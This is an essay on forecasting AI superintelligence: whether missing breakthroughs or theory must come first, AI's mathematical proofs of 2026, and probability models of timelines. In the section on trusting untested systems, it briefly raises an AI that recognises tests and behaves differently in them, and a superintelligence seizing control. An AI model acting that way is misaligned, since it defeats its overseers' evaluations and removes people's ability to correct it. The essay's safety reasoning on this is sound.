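He also thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from chatbots. Their fluency shows that machines have become surprisingly general, but also that conversation needs less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. Demski worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI couldn't yet do. He thought current models were already slightly creative, and that larger models and better training would make them more so.

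### Unlimited retries

Another participant compared the search for missing abilities to whack-a-mole, arguing that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that this matters much more for safety, where one mistake may be fatal, than for building capable AI, where researchers can try again.

Being able to retry after a failure makes a large difference. Suppose there are 20 problems and each attempt at one has a 90% chance of working. If a single failure ends the whole effort, the chance of solving all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With unlimited retries, success is certain and takes only about 22 attempts on average. But retries take time, and if each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the same 20 problems take about 20,000 attempts on average.

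Benson-Tilsen believes the missing ideas are of this harder kind. Most researchers never have one, he said, and a genius might have several in a lifetime, so ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many. He also thought OpenAI and its competitors were mostly working on the wrong problems, so tripling their speed would achieve little.

Demski also argued that AI doesn't have to match people at everything before it can "take the wheel" and speed up the search for whatever is still missing. He thought AI research had been severely short of people to implement ideas. A professor's plan for an AI system might take generations of graduate students 30 years to carry out. If AI could do it in a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea in the literature and quickly learn which ones worked, even if the AI never had an idea of its own.

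This argument has held up well, because AI already lets Anthropic's researchers test far more ideas than they used to. A commenter on the debate had argued that the real obstacle was agency, the ability to get things done over a long period, because Claude had just failed badly at running a small vending-machine business. The commenter promised to reconsider if AI could do realistic software tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours. AI has arguably passed that mark, though agents still fail many shorter tasks.

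By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 50–60% to about 30%. He had realised that meeting that date would require either one or two more changes in training as important as the last ones, or success through scale alone before the money ran out around 2028. He gave scale alone less than a 10% chance, so even his forecast depended mainly on new ideas. Benson-Tilsen's forecast was about 1% or less.

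Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas could count as theoretical breakthroughs or algorithmic advances, depending on how they are found. He expects them to require deep insight. But evolution produced them without understanding, so a search run by AI might do the same if it got good enough feedback. He argues plausibly that this feedback is hard to supply, because performance on a task that can be clearly scored after an hour is weak evidence of a skill that takes years to show its value.

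Benson-Tilsen thought language models probably wouldn't invent many interesting mathematical concepts or do insightful science on their own in the next few years. AI has since proved famous conjectures, but his predictions weren't about that. The small tests in which models were better at designing studies than at choosing questions fit his view.

### Learning from less

Benson-Tilsen also predicted that nobody would soon match the leading models of 2025 with a tiny fraction of their training data. He first suggested 300 times less, and later 1,000 or 3,000 times less. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A 3,000-fold cut would leave 5 billion tokens, or nearly 4 billion words, which is about what two dozen people would read in total if each read a book a week for thirty years.

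Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given quantity of data. It matters because some subjects offer very little data. A person who can learn from ten examples what a model learns from ten thousand will do better in a new field of science, where only ten examples may exist.

The main evidence that language models could become much more efficient is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train them on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Competitors reached about the level of GPT-2 by changing the models' design and training on the same text repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen asked what this showed, since GPT-2 is far worse than a modern model. Demski answered that if the design of language models were fundamentally wasteful, so little data shouldn't have been enough to reach even GPT-2's level. The competitors had small budgets, and he found it plausible that a company could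 reach GPT-4's level in the same way.

BabyLM shows that a model can learn fluent language without trillions of words, but not that it can learn to reason from as little data, and Benson-Tilsen's prediction is about reasoning. The leading models of 2026 can't settle the question, because their developers want the best result and have little reason to limit the training data. If, as Demski expects, a solution comes from more passes over the data, better designs or larger networks, it will be an algorithmic advance.

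### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI still needs continual learning, long-term memory, hierarchical planning and consistency, among other abilities, to reach AGI. In a January 2025 interview, he also asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. He still put AGI three to five years away.

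Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A company trains a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, then stops adjusting them. If it simply kept training the model on new material, the model would tend to lose old skills. A finished model can still learn within a conversation, but only from what fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. When Claude played a Pokémon game in 2025, it had to keep summarising what it had done to free up space, and it went round in circles partly because the summaries left out places it had already been.

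| Missing ability | What systems of late 2026 do | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Use notes and long contexts until the company trains a new model | Algorithmic advance |
| Long-term memory | Search stored notes and earlier work, with some loss | Algorithmic advance |
| Hierarchical planning | Finish some research tasks that take a person days | Algorithmic advance |
| Consistency | Do very hard tasks, yet fail some easier ones | Algorithmic advance |
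| Inventing important hypotheses | Choose experiments well, but research questions less well | Unclear, possibly a theoretical breakthrough |

Researchers have worked on these problems for decades. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a distant goal into smaller ones, go back to the early 1990s. The problems may remain unsolved because they are very hard, or because the early methods lacked the computing power to work, as happened with neural networks.

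Hassabis has recently become more optimistic. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he expects difficulties but no insurmountable obstacle. Accounts of the interview don't specify how many breakthroughs remain, though 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, so scientific originality evidently remains part of his standard.

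His predicted dates have changed less than the headlines suggest. In January 2025 he said three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030, and in October 2026 he said two to three years, which meant late 2028 to late 2029. The October forecast was 8 to 20 months earlier than the one he gave in June 2026, when he was again saying three to five years. Someone who expects every gap on this list to be filled by 2029 must regard most of them as engineering problems, or expect AI to help a great deal.

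### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He argues that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. He thinks the machine should learn mainly from video and experience, because text describes the physical world in little detail. It should predict abstract features of a scene, such as where a ball will land, and ignore details like the movement of every leaf. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on such systems.

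One of his arguments is about data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes,

about as much as the text used to train a large language model. On this count children aren't so economical with data after all. But children who are born blind also grow up intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

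Another argument is that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of going irreparably wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The arithmetic is right, but models that reason at length can detect mistakes and fix them. Claude helped to write a proof of 17 million lines, which would have been impossible if every error had been irreparable.

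LeCun's approach has had some success in robotics. His group at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, after training it on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in places that weren't in its training data. These are simple tasks, and the result doesn't show that a language model couldn't learn them.

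The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in the 1990s, arguing that the world is its own best model and that a machine can act intelligently by reacting to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that reacting isn't enough for agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a robot will try a sticky door 100 times, and we let it aim for either more than k openings or at most k. If it always picks the more likely goal as we raise k, and switches when k reaches 30, it must in effect predict that the door opens about 30% of the time. With enough questions of this kind, we can work out a model of the whole environment from the robot's choices.

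The theorem also gives the accuracy of that model. If P is the true probability of an outcome, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a door opens half the time, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of 101 steps must estimate that chance to within about 7.5 percentage points. An agent with a 90% failure rate needs about the same accuracy if its goals have 1,001 steps. Agents whose goals extend only to the next step need no world model. The proof assumes a fully observable environment with fixed rules, so it doesn't apply exactly to real life.

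Richens and colleagues support LeCun's claim that general AI needs a world model, but not his claim that it needs a special design. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal picture of the board. When researchers altered that picture, the model's predictions changed to match. Language models may not learn enough about the physical world this way, and a better design might learn faster. Such a design would be an algorithmic advance, and AI that only has to do AI research might not need it.

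These theorems also suggest that the missing abilities overlap. An agent that can plan over long periods must have a world model, and one that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned much about causes. Counting causality, planning and world models as three separate breakthroughs would therefore exaggerate how much remains to be discovered.

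## Can powerful AI be built before its theory is understood?

Engineers have often built a technology first and worked out its theory afterwards, and AI has mostly developed in that order since 2012. Anyone who thinks theoretical breakthroughs must come before a Singularity needs a reason to expect the remaining steps to be different. Some technologies have needed the theory first, such as the atomic bomb, which nobody could have built without nuclear physics.

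### Scale and trial since 2012

Today's AI boom goes back to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The network's basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. The team added more than a million labelled photographs, two graphics cards made for video games, and a few tricks they kept because they worked.

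Much of what researchers have learned since then comes from measurement. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of adjustable parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, should have a loss of about 2.00. One with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens should reach about 1.94, and when DeepMind built such a model, it beat much larger ones. Yet nobody had derived the exponents from a theory of learning. The formula also doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so companies have to train it to find out.

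Patel concludes that deep learning's progress over the past decade and a half has not required much new theory. Neural networks still depend on plenty of old theory. They learn using calculus, and a language model's loss comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### The transformer and its parts

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Until then, the leading translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Details from the start of a long sentence tended to get lost. Each step also had to wait for the previous one, so the networks made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

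A transformer instead uses attention, which lets each word draw information directly from the others. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores one word's query against another's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values.

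Suppose that in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" gets a score of 2 with "trophy", 1 with "suitcase" and 0 with "fit", and that we ignore the other words. The network raises e to each score, giving 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total. It then draws 67% of the information for "it" from "trophy", 24% from "suitcase" and 9% from "fit".

The design does contain a little theory. If the lists are 64 numbers long and the numbers are random with a standard deviation of 1, the scores will have a standard deviation of √64 = 8. Scores that large would put almost all the weight on one word and make training difficult, so the transformer divides every score by 8. The inventors only suspected that this explanation was correct.

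Most of the parts already existed:

| Part | What it does | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Picks out the relevant words when translating | September 2014 |
| Adam | Sets the size of each parameter's adjustments during training | December 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks trainable | December 2015 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | January 2016 |
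| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network to a manageable size | July 2016 |

The boldest step was to stop reading word by word and rely on attention. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has a half-finished essay on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen that attention could help with parallel training and long sequences. The dates support a gap of one year more clearly than two, because in mid-2015 an inventor would have had to find substitutes for the last three parts in the table, although a technique related to residual connections was already in print. Whether the gap was one year or two, the delay was not due to a missing theorem.

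Nobody had yet tried the right combination. The smaller of the original transformers took 12 hours to train on eight chips, or four chip-days. Suppose a laboratory had 30 promising techniques and trained a model of that size with every set of five. The 142,506 models would take about 570,000 chip-days, so a company with 10,000 such chips could train them all in 57 days. The real search would be harder, because the same five parts can be put together in many ways and the 30 techniques can only be chosen with hindsight. But researchers could rule out most combinations with smaller experiments, and AI agents are well suited to this kind of work.

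Much of the later progress came from scale. GPT-3 had about 800 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the original paper, with few changes to the design. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several variants of one of its layers and found some that worked better. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Many later models use one of these variants.

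### Steam engines and atomic bombs

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists completed the basic laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then, engineers had cut the coal needed for a given amount of pumping by more than 90%.

The theory was still useful because it puts an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine. The limit is 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, it is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Raising the steam to 200 °C raises the limit to 34%. An engineer who knows this can stop looking for a perfect low-temperature engine and work on boilers strong enough for hotter steam.

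By contrast, physicists understood the basic theory of the atomic bomb before anyone built one. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists quickly explained it, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design in a full nuclear explosion.

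Nobody could have reached that bomb by tinkering. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. If each one causes two more, the 80th generation contains 2^80 fissions, enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium. If each causes an average of only 0.9, the chain has almost always died out by then. So a lump of uranium that is slightly too small doesn't make a weak bomb that someone could improve. The material was also so hard to produce that the builders had too little for many failed attempts.

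People can build a technology before they understand its theory if a poor version works a little and they have the means to keep trying. Newcomen's engine wasted more than 99% of its fuel's energy but was still useful at a coal mine. Language models are similar, because even a small one can write, though badly, and every improvement shows up in the loss.

Human intelligence probably developed as the steam engine did, through a series of working versions. Evolution can't plan ahead, so it must have reached the human brain through a long line of animals whose brains were already useful to them. That counts against the idea that general intelligence requires a complete theory first. But if Benson-Tilsen is right that short training tasks can't easily supply the feedback evolution had, AI companies could struggle for a long time to build systems capable of original thought, even though evolution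 produced such thought without a theory.

### What AI proved in late 2026

Even if some theory has to come first, AI may be able to find it. AI settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics and computer science between September and December 2026, with very different amounts of human help.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Staff chose the problem and assigned some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and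 passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system and a rival team both relied heavily on an unusual approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every possibility takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so in this case understanding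 quickly followed the discovery.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis took much closer guidance. The hypothesis is that the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion known to lie there from about 42% to 67%, but the company didn't expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that some 650 ideas failed before that partial result, while people mostly offered encouragement.

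Levent Alpöge released the full proof three months later. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. There is no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version ran to 60,000 pages.

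In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, and the model constructed counterexamples. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. Smooth equivalence also requires the map and its inverse to have derivatives everywhere. The function y = x³ is not a smooth equivalence because its inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero.

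This problem did need a new concept. To show that two spaces are not smoothly equivalent, topologists need an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. In *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, Freedman, Gompf and colleagues (2010) wrote that topologists had known possible counterexamples for over 30 years, but until recently had no invariant that might distinguish them from the ordinary sphere. The new candidate invariants came from Khovanov homology, invented around 2000.

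One of the model's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", a later construction based on Khovanov homology. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison recognised in this proof a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The other proof counts objects called monopoles, and OpenAI proved this version in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). So a concept that looked indispensable was only one of two ways to reach the answer. The breakthroughs that AI supposedly needs could also turn out to have alternatives.

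New theorems don't automatically make AI better. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) mentions an October proof by OpenAI about multiplying matrices, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their computing power. The proof shows that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can grow roughly as n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. These exponents suggest a threefold saving for n = 10,000, but they leave out a constant factor, which in earlier record-setting methods was so large that nobody used them in practice.

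### Solving problems and posing them

People posed all of these problems and in several cases also supplied the main concepts. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that this work is the deeper part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation, then symbolic manipulation, and are now taking over proof. But in August 2026 Ord saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

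He points out that a perfect theorem-prover would still need someone to choose its theorems. An 80-character line drawn from 50 symbols can be filled in about 10^136 ways. Most are gibberish, but there are far too many meaningful ones to try them all, even at one per microsecond. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without going through the others. Ord adds that if a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, asking whether it is true already supplies 199 of them, and the answer supplies the last. But this count measures length and is a poor guide to difficulty, since mathematicians have spent 167 years on the last bit of the Riemann hypothesis.

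One of Ord's examples is probability theory, which mathematicians developed in the seventeenth century, although nothing fundamental stopped anyone from inventing it in antiquity. He also thinks the key ideas behind curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. An idea can therefore go undiscovered for a very long time even when it is easy to understand, and this is probably the best historical support for the view that a Singularity could be far away.

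But the history of probability also shows that solving a stated problem can open a field. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked on an old puzzle about dividing the stakes of an interrupted game. Suppose the first player to win three rounds gets 64 coins, and the game stops at 2–1. If the leader won the next round, he would get all 64, and if he lost it, the players would be tied and each should get 32. The leader's fair share is the average, 48. The concept of expected value began with this reasoning. An AI good at solving stated problems might come across new concepts in the same way, though mathematicians would still have to notice which were worth keeping.

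The results up to August fit Ord's picture. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted them into counterexamples and applications of known techniques that experts hadn't thought to try. The disproof of the Poincaré conjecture is also a counterexample. The Riemann proof is harder to classify, because nobody yet understands it well enough to tell whether it contains new concepts.

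Patel agrees that AI has been better at solving problems than at posing them, but argues that the abilities Ord finds missing may matter less than people think, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them. Those abilities matter in mathematics, where the aim is to extend human understanding. In AI research, companies mainly want to know which changes to training make a model better, and they can do without knowing why. Working through thousands of minor ideas would therefore be very profitable in machine learning, even though it would be tedious in mathematics.

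The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, whereas testing an idea about training uses scarce chips, and an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one. Patel's argument also works best where progress can be measured. If the next step is an ability that nobody knows how to measure, choosing what to measure is the kind of question Ord has in mind. Patel is probably right about the near future, when there is still a lot to gain from better versions of known methods, but he can't infer from mathematics whether those methods are enough for superintelligence.

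### A machine that works but that nobody can vouch for

OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on 28 August 2026 and had the solution on 5 September. When it announced the result three days later, it said it was focusing on understanding the model.

People who worry about safety think the theory should come first. They can agree that a superintelligence could be built without a theory and still think that nobody should trust it. Yudkowsky's "deep insights" were meant to justify that trust.

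Testing can't easily replace the theory. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about one in 10,000, so a system used 100 million times a day could fail about 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A system intelligent enough to recognise a test might behave differently in it, and no test can reproduce a situation in which the system is already more powerful than its makers.

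The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people can trust something they don't understand. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless expressed full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. People had to understand only the statement and the checkers, which are tiny compared with the 17 million lines of code.

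In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something similar for AI systems. People would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, and a checker would verify a proof that the system meets the specification. In principle, even an untrustworthy AI could write that proof. But nobody has a precise statement of "this system will not harm people", as mathematicians do of the Riemann hypothesis. Writing one would require definitions of harm, of a system's influence on the world, and of much else that philosophers still argue about. If those definitions are wrong, even a valid proof could lead people to trust an unsafe system.

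Other technologies became safe without this much theory. Steam boilers exploded for most of the nineteenth century and killed thousands of people, until engineers made them much safer through inspections, better materials and rules based largely on past accidents. AI companies may be able to do the same with AI whose mistakes people can survive. But this method requires people to survive failures and learn from them, which might not be possible if a superintelligence seized control.

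The claim that theory must come first therefore has two nearly opposite meanings. Suppose that by 2032 companies will have everything they need to build a superintelligence except the relevant theory, which will arrive in 2045. If the theory is needed to make the machine work, superintelligence is delayed until 2045, and everyone has 13 more years to prepare. If it is needed only to make the machine safe, companies can still build a superintelligence by trial and error in 2032, and for 13 years nobody will be able to vouch for its safety. Anyone who cites missing theory as a reason to relax has to show that the machine won't work without it.

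AI may even widen the gap between capabilities and safety theory. AI has advanced fastest on problems with a score, and the work of making models more capable consists largely of such problems. Safety theory still lacks many basic definitions, and finding them is close to what Ord thinks AI has yet to show it can do. AI could still help a great deal once people have turned part of the safety problem into a precise statement, like the Riemann hypothesis.

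A lack of safety theory could also delay a Singularity if governments or companies decided to wait for that theory. OpenAI wrote in its Navier–Stokes announcement that its mission may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress. The length of the delay would depend on how long every capable developer was willing to wait.

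## How do required breakthroughs change the probability of a date?

A Singularity within 15 years is very unlikely if it requires several breakthroughs that must happen one after another. But the probability of a date that close usually depends less on how many breakthroughs might be needed than on the chance that none are.

### Waiting for several discoveries

In a simple model, a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, however long people have waited, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If the average wait is m years, the chance that the breakthrough comes within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m). With an illustrative average wait of 10 years, the chance within 15 years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

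Now suppose that three breakthroughs must come in order, because each builds on the last. The total wait then follows an Erlang distribution, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic. To work it out, imagine that research keeps producing breakthroughs at an average rate of one every 10 years. Fifteen years then bring 1.5 on average, and the list is still unfinished if the actual number is 0, 1 or 2:

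- The chance of none is e^(−1.5) = 22.3%.
- The chance of exactly one is 1.5 × 22.3% = 33.5%.
- The chance of exactly two is (1.5² / 2) × 22.3% = 25.1%.

These add up to 80.9%, so the chance of finishing all three within 15 years is about 19%. For k breakthroughs in sequence, with x = t/m, the general formula is

P(finished within t years) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

| Required breakthroughs | Finished within 15 years | Finished within 30 years |
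|---|---|---|
| One | 78% | 95% |
| Two in sequence | 44% | 80% |
| Three in sequence | 19% | 58% |
| Five in sequence | 2% | 18% |
| Three in parallel | 47% | 86% |
| Three in sequence, at three times the rate | 83% | 99% |
| Five in sequence, at three times the rate | 47% | 95% |

Three breakthroughs are much more likely to all arrive by a given date if they can be pursued in parallel rather than in sequence, because different groups can work on all of them from the start. Each has a 78% chance of arriving within 15 years, so the chance that all three do is 0.78³, or about 47%. All the figures are upper limits on the chance of a Singularity, since somebody still has to turn the last breakthrough into a working system.

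Each additional required step lengthens the expected wait. Even if the expected total stays the same, dividing it into more steps makes an early finish less likely. A single breakthrough with an average wait of 50 years has a 26% chance of coming within 15 years. Five successive steps averaging 10 years each have only a 2% chance of being completed in that time, because several of them would have to go faster than average. Two forecasters who agree on the average date can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten on the probability of a Singularity within 15 years.

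The bottom two rows show how much the chance depends on whether AI speeds up discovery. Tripling the rate gives researchers the equivalent of 45 years instead of 15. If the tripling starts only after five years, they get the equivalent of 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 years, and the chance of finishing three breakthroughs in sequence is 68%.

But AI might not speed up every kind of discovery equally. Suppose it triples the rate for two of the three breakthroughs, but the third needs the sort of original idea that Benson-Tilsen thinks AI can't supply, and still takes 10 years on average. The chance of finishing within 15 years is then 54%. Even if AI could make the other two instantly, the chance would rise only to 78%.

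### What if nothing is missing?

All of this assumes that the list is right. Let q be the probability that companies can get to a Singularity without any of the breakthroughs on it. Then

If q is the probability that nothing is missing, and 1 − q is the probability that the list of required breakthroughs is right, then P(Singularity by the date) = q × P(by the date if nothing is missing) + (1 − q) × P(by the date if the list is right).

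To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that a Singularity is certain within 15 years if no breakthroughs are needed, and that otherwise it happens as soon as the last one is made.

| q | Three in sequence, 15 years | Three in sequence, 30 years | Five in sequence, 15 years | Five in sequence, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 58% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 27% | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% | 70% | 31% | 43% |
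| 50% | 60% | 79% | 51% | 59% |
| 70% | 76% | 87% | 71% | 76% |

With five breakthroughs and 15 years, the overall probability is almost exactly q. If q is 30%, cutting the list from five breakthroughs to four raises the overall probability only from 31% to 35%, whereas raising q by ten points raises it by nearly ten points. Changing q matters much less when the list is short and the date is distant. If only one breakthrough is missing, it has a 95% chance of arriving within 30 years anyway.

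It is too generous to assume that a Singularity within 15 years is certain if nothing is missing. If the chance is only 80% in that case, a q of 50% contributes 40 percentage points instead of 50. But a confident forecast of a long wait still requires confidence that something is missing, and a long list of candidate breakthroughs doesn't justify that confidence.

### Nielsen's three steps

Forecasters often use a simpler method that ignores waiting times and gives each step a probability of happening by a fixed date. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen multiplied three such probabilities:

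P(Singularity) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of three steps: human-level AI within 100 years, AI that rapidly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and a resulting transformation of the world. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 10% to 90% for each of the first two and from 20% to 90% for the third, which gives a product between 0.2% and 73%. For people with more moderate views, he narrowed the ranges and got roughly 1% to 50%.

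He excluded more extreme probabilities because they would imply knowledge that nobody had. To give human-level AI only a 1% chance within a century, someone would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing. To give it 99%, they would have to rule out unknown bottlenecks and a collapse of civilisation.

One reader worried that this reasoning would make any wild idea respectable, since we are ignorant about so many things. Nielsen replied by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot orbiting Saturn. Very few spacecraft have been there, and engineers would have noticed the extra weight of a teapot. We can give the teapot a tiny probability because we know a lot about how it would have to get there, but nobody knew that much about the route to human-level AI.

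Another reader proposed an extra step between B and C: the superintelligent machines would have to care about the physical world instead of disappearing into virtual ones. Nielsen answered that the extra step doesn't change the estimate, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to the original P(C given B). The reader replied that someone who gave each smaller step a probability of 0.2 to 0.9 would get a combined range of 0.04 to 0.81, so the result would depend on how many steps the forecaster used.

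Nielsen's mathematics was correct, but so was the reader's point about how people choose numbers. Nielsen's range is for a whole century, so we can't learn much from his calculation about the next 15 to 30 years. Someone could give human-level AI an 80% chance over 100 years and a 10% chance over 15.

### Ten steps and a chance of under 1%

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used a much longer chain. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour.

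| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
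| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The paper's case for a long wait rests mostly on costs, factories and disruptions, and very little on missing ideas. It gives the algorithms a 60% chance, almost exactly what the waiting-time model gives for two breakthroughs in sequence over 20 years (59%). Making the algorithms certain raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and making fast learning certain as well raises it to 1.7%.

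Their milestone is also hard to reach because it includes nearly all physical work. AI that only had to take over AI research wouldn't need cheap robots, and it might then help design them.

Christiano objected that the steps were not separate requirements. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and clever software can make up for clumsy robots. He compared the estimate to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. If the distributions are normal, the total has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five numbers are above average is only 1/2^5, or about 3%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that every step goes well, when the forecaster needs the chance that they go well enough in total.

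Sanders replied that the probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he and Allyn-Feuer would otherwise have given far lower ones for steps like chip production. This accounts for correlation between the steps, but it doesn't answer Christiano's main point. If AGI can arrive even when some steps go badly, then even a correct probability that every step goes well underestimates the chance of AGI. Christiano acknowledged that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's figure for running costs allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

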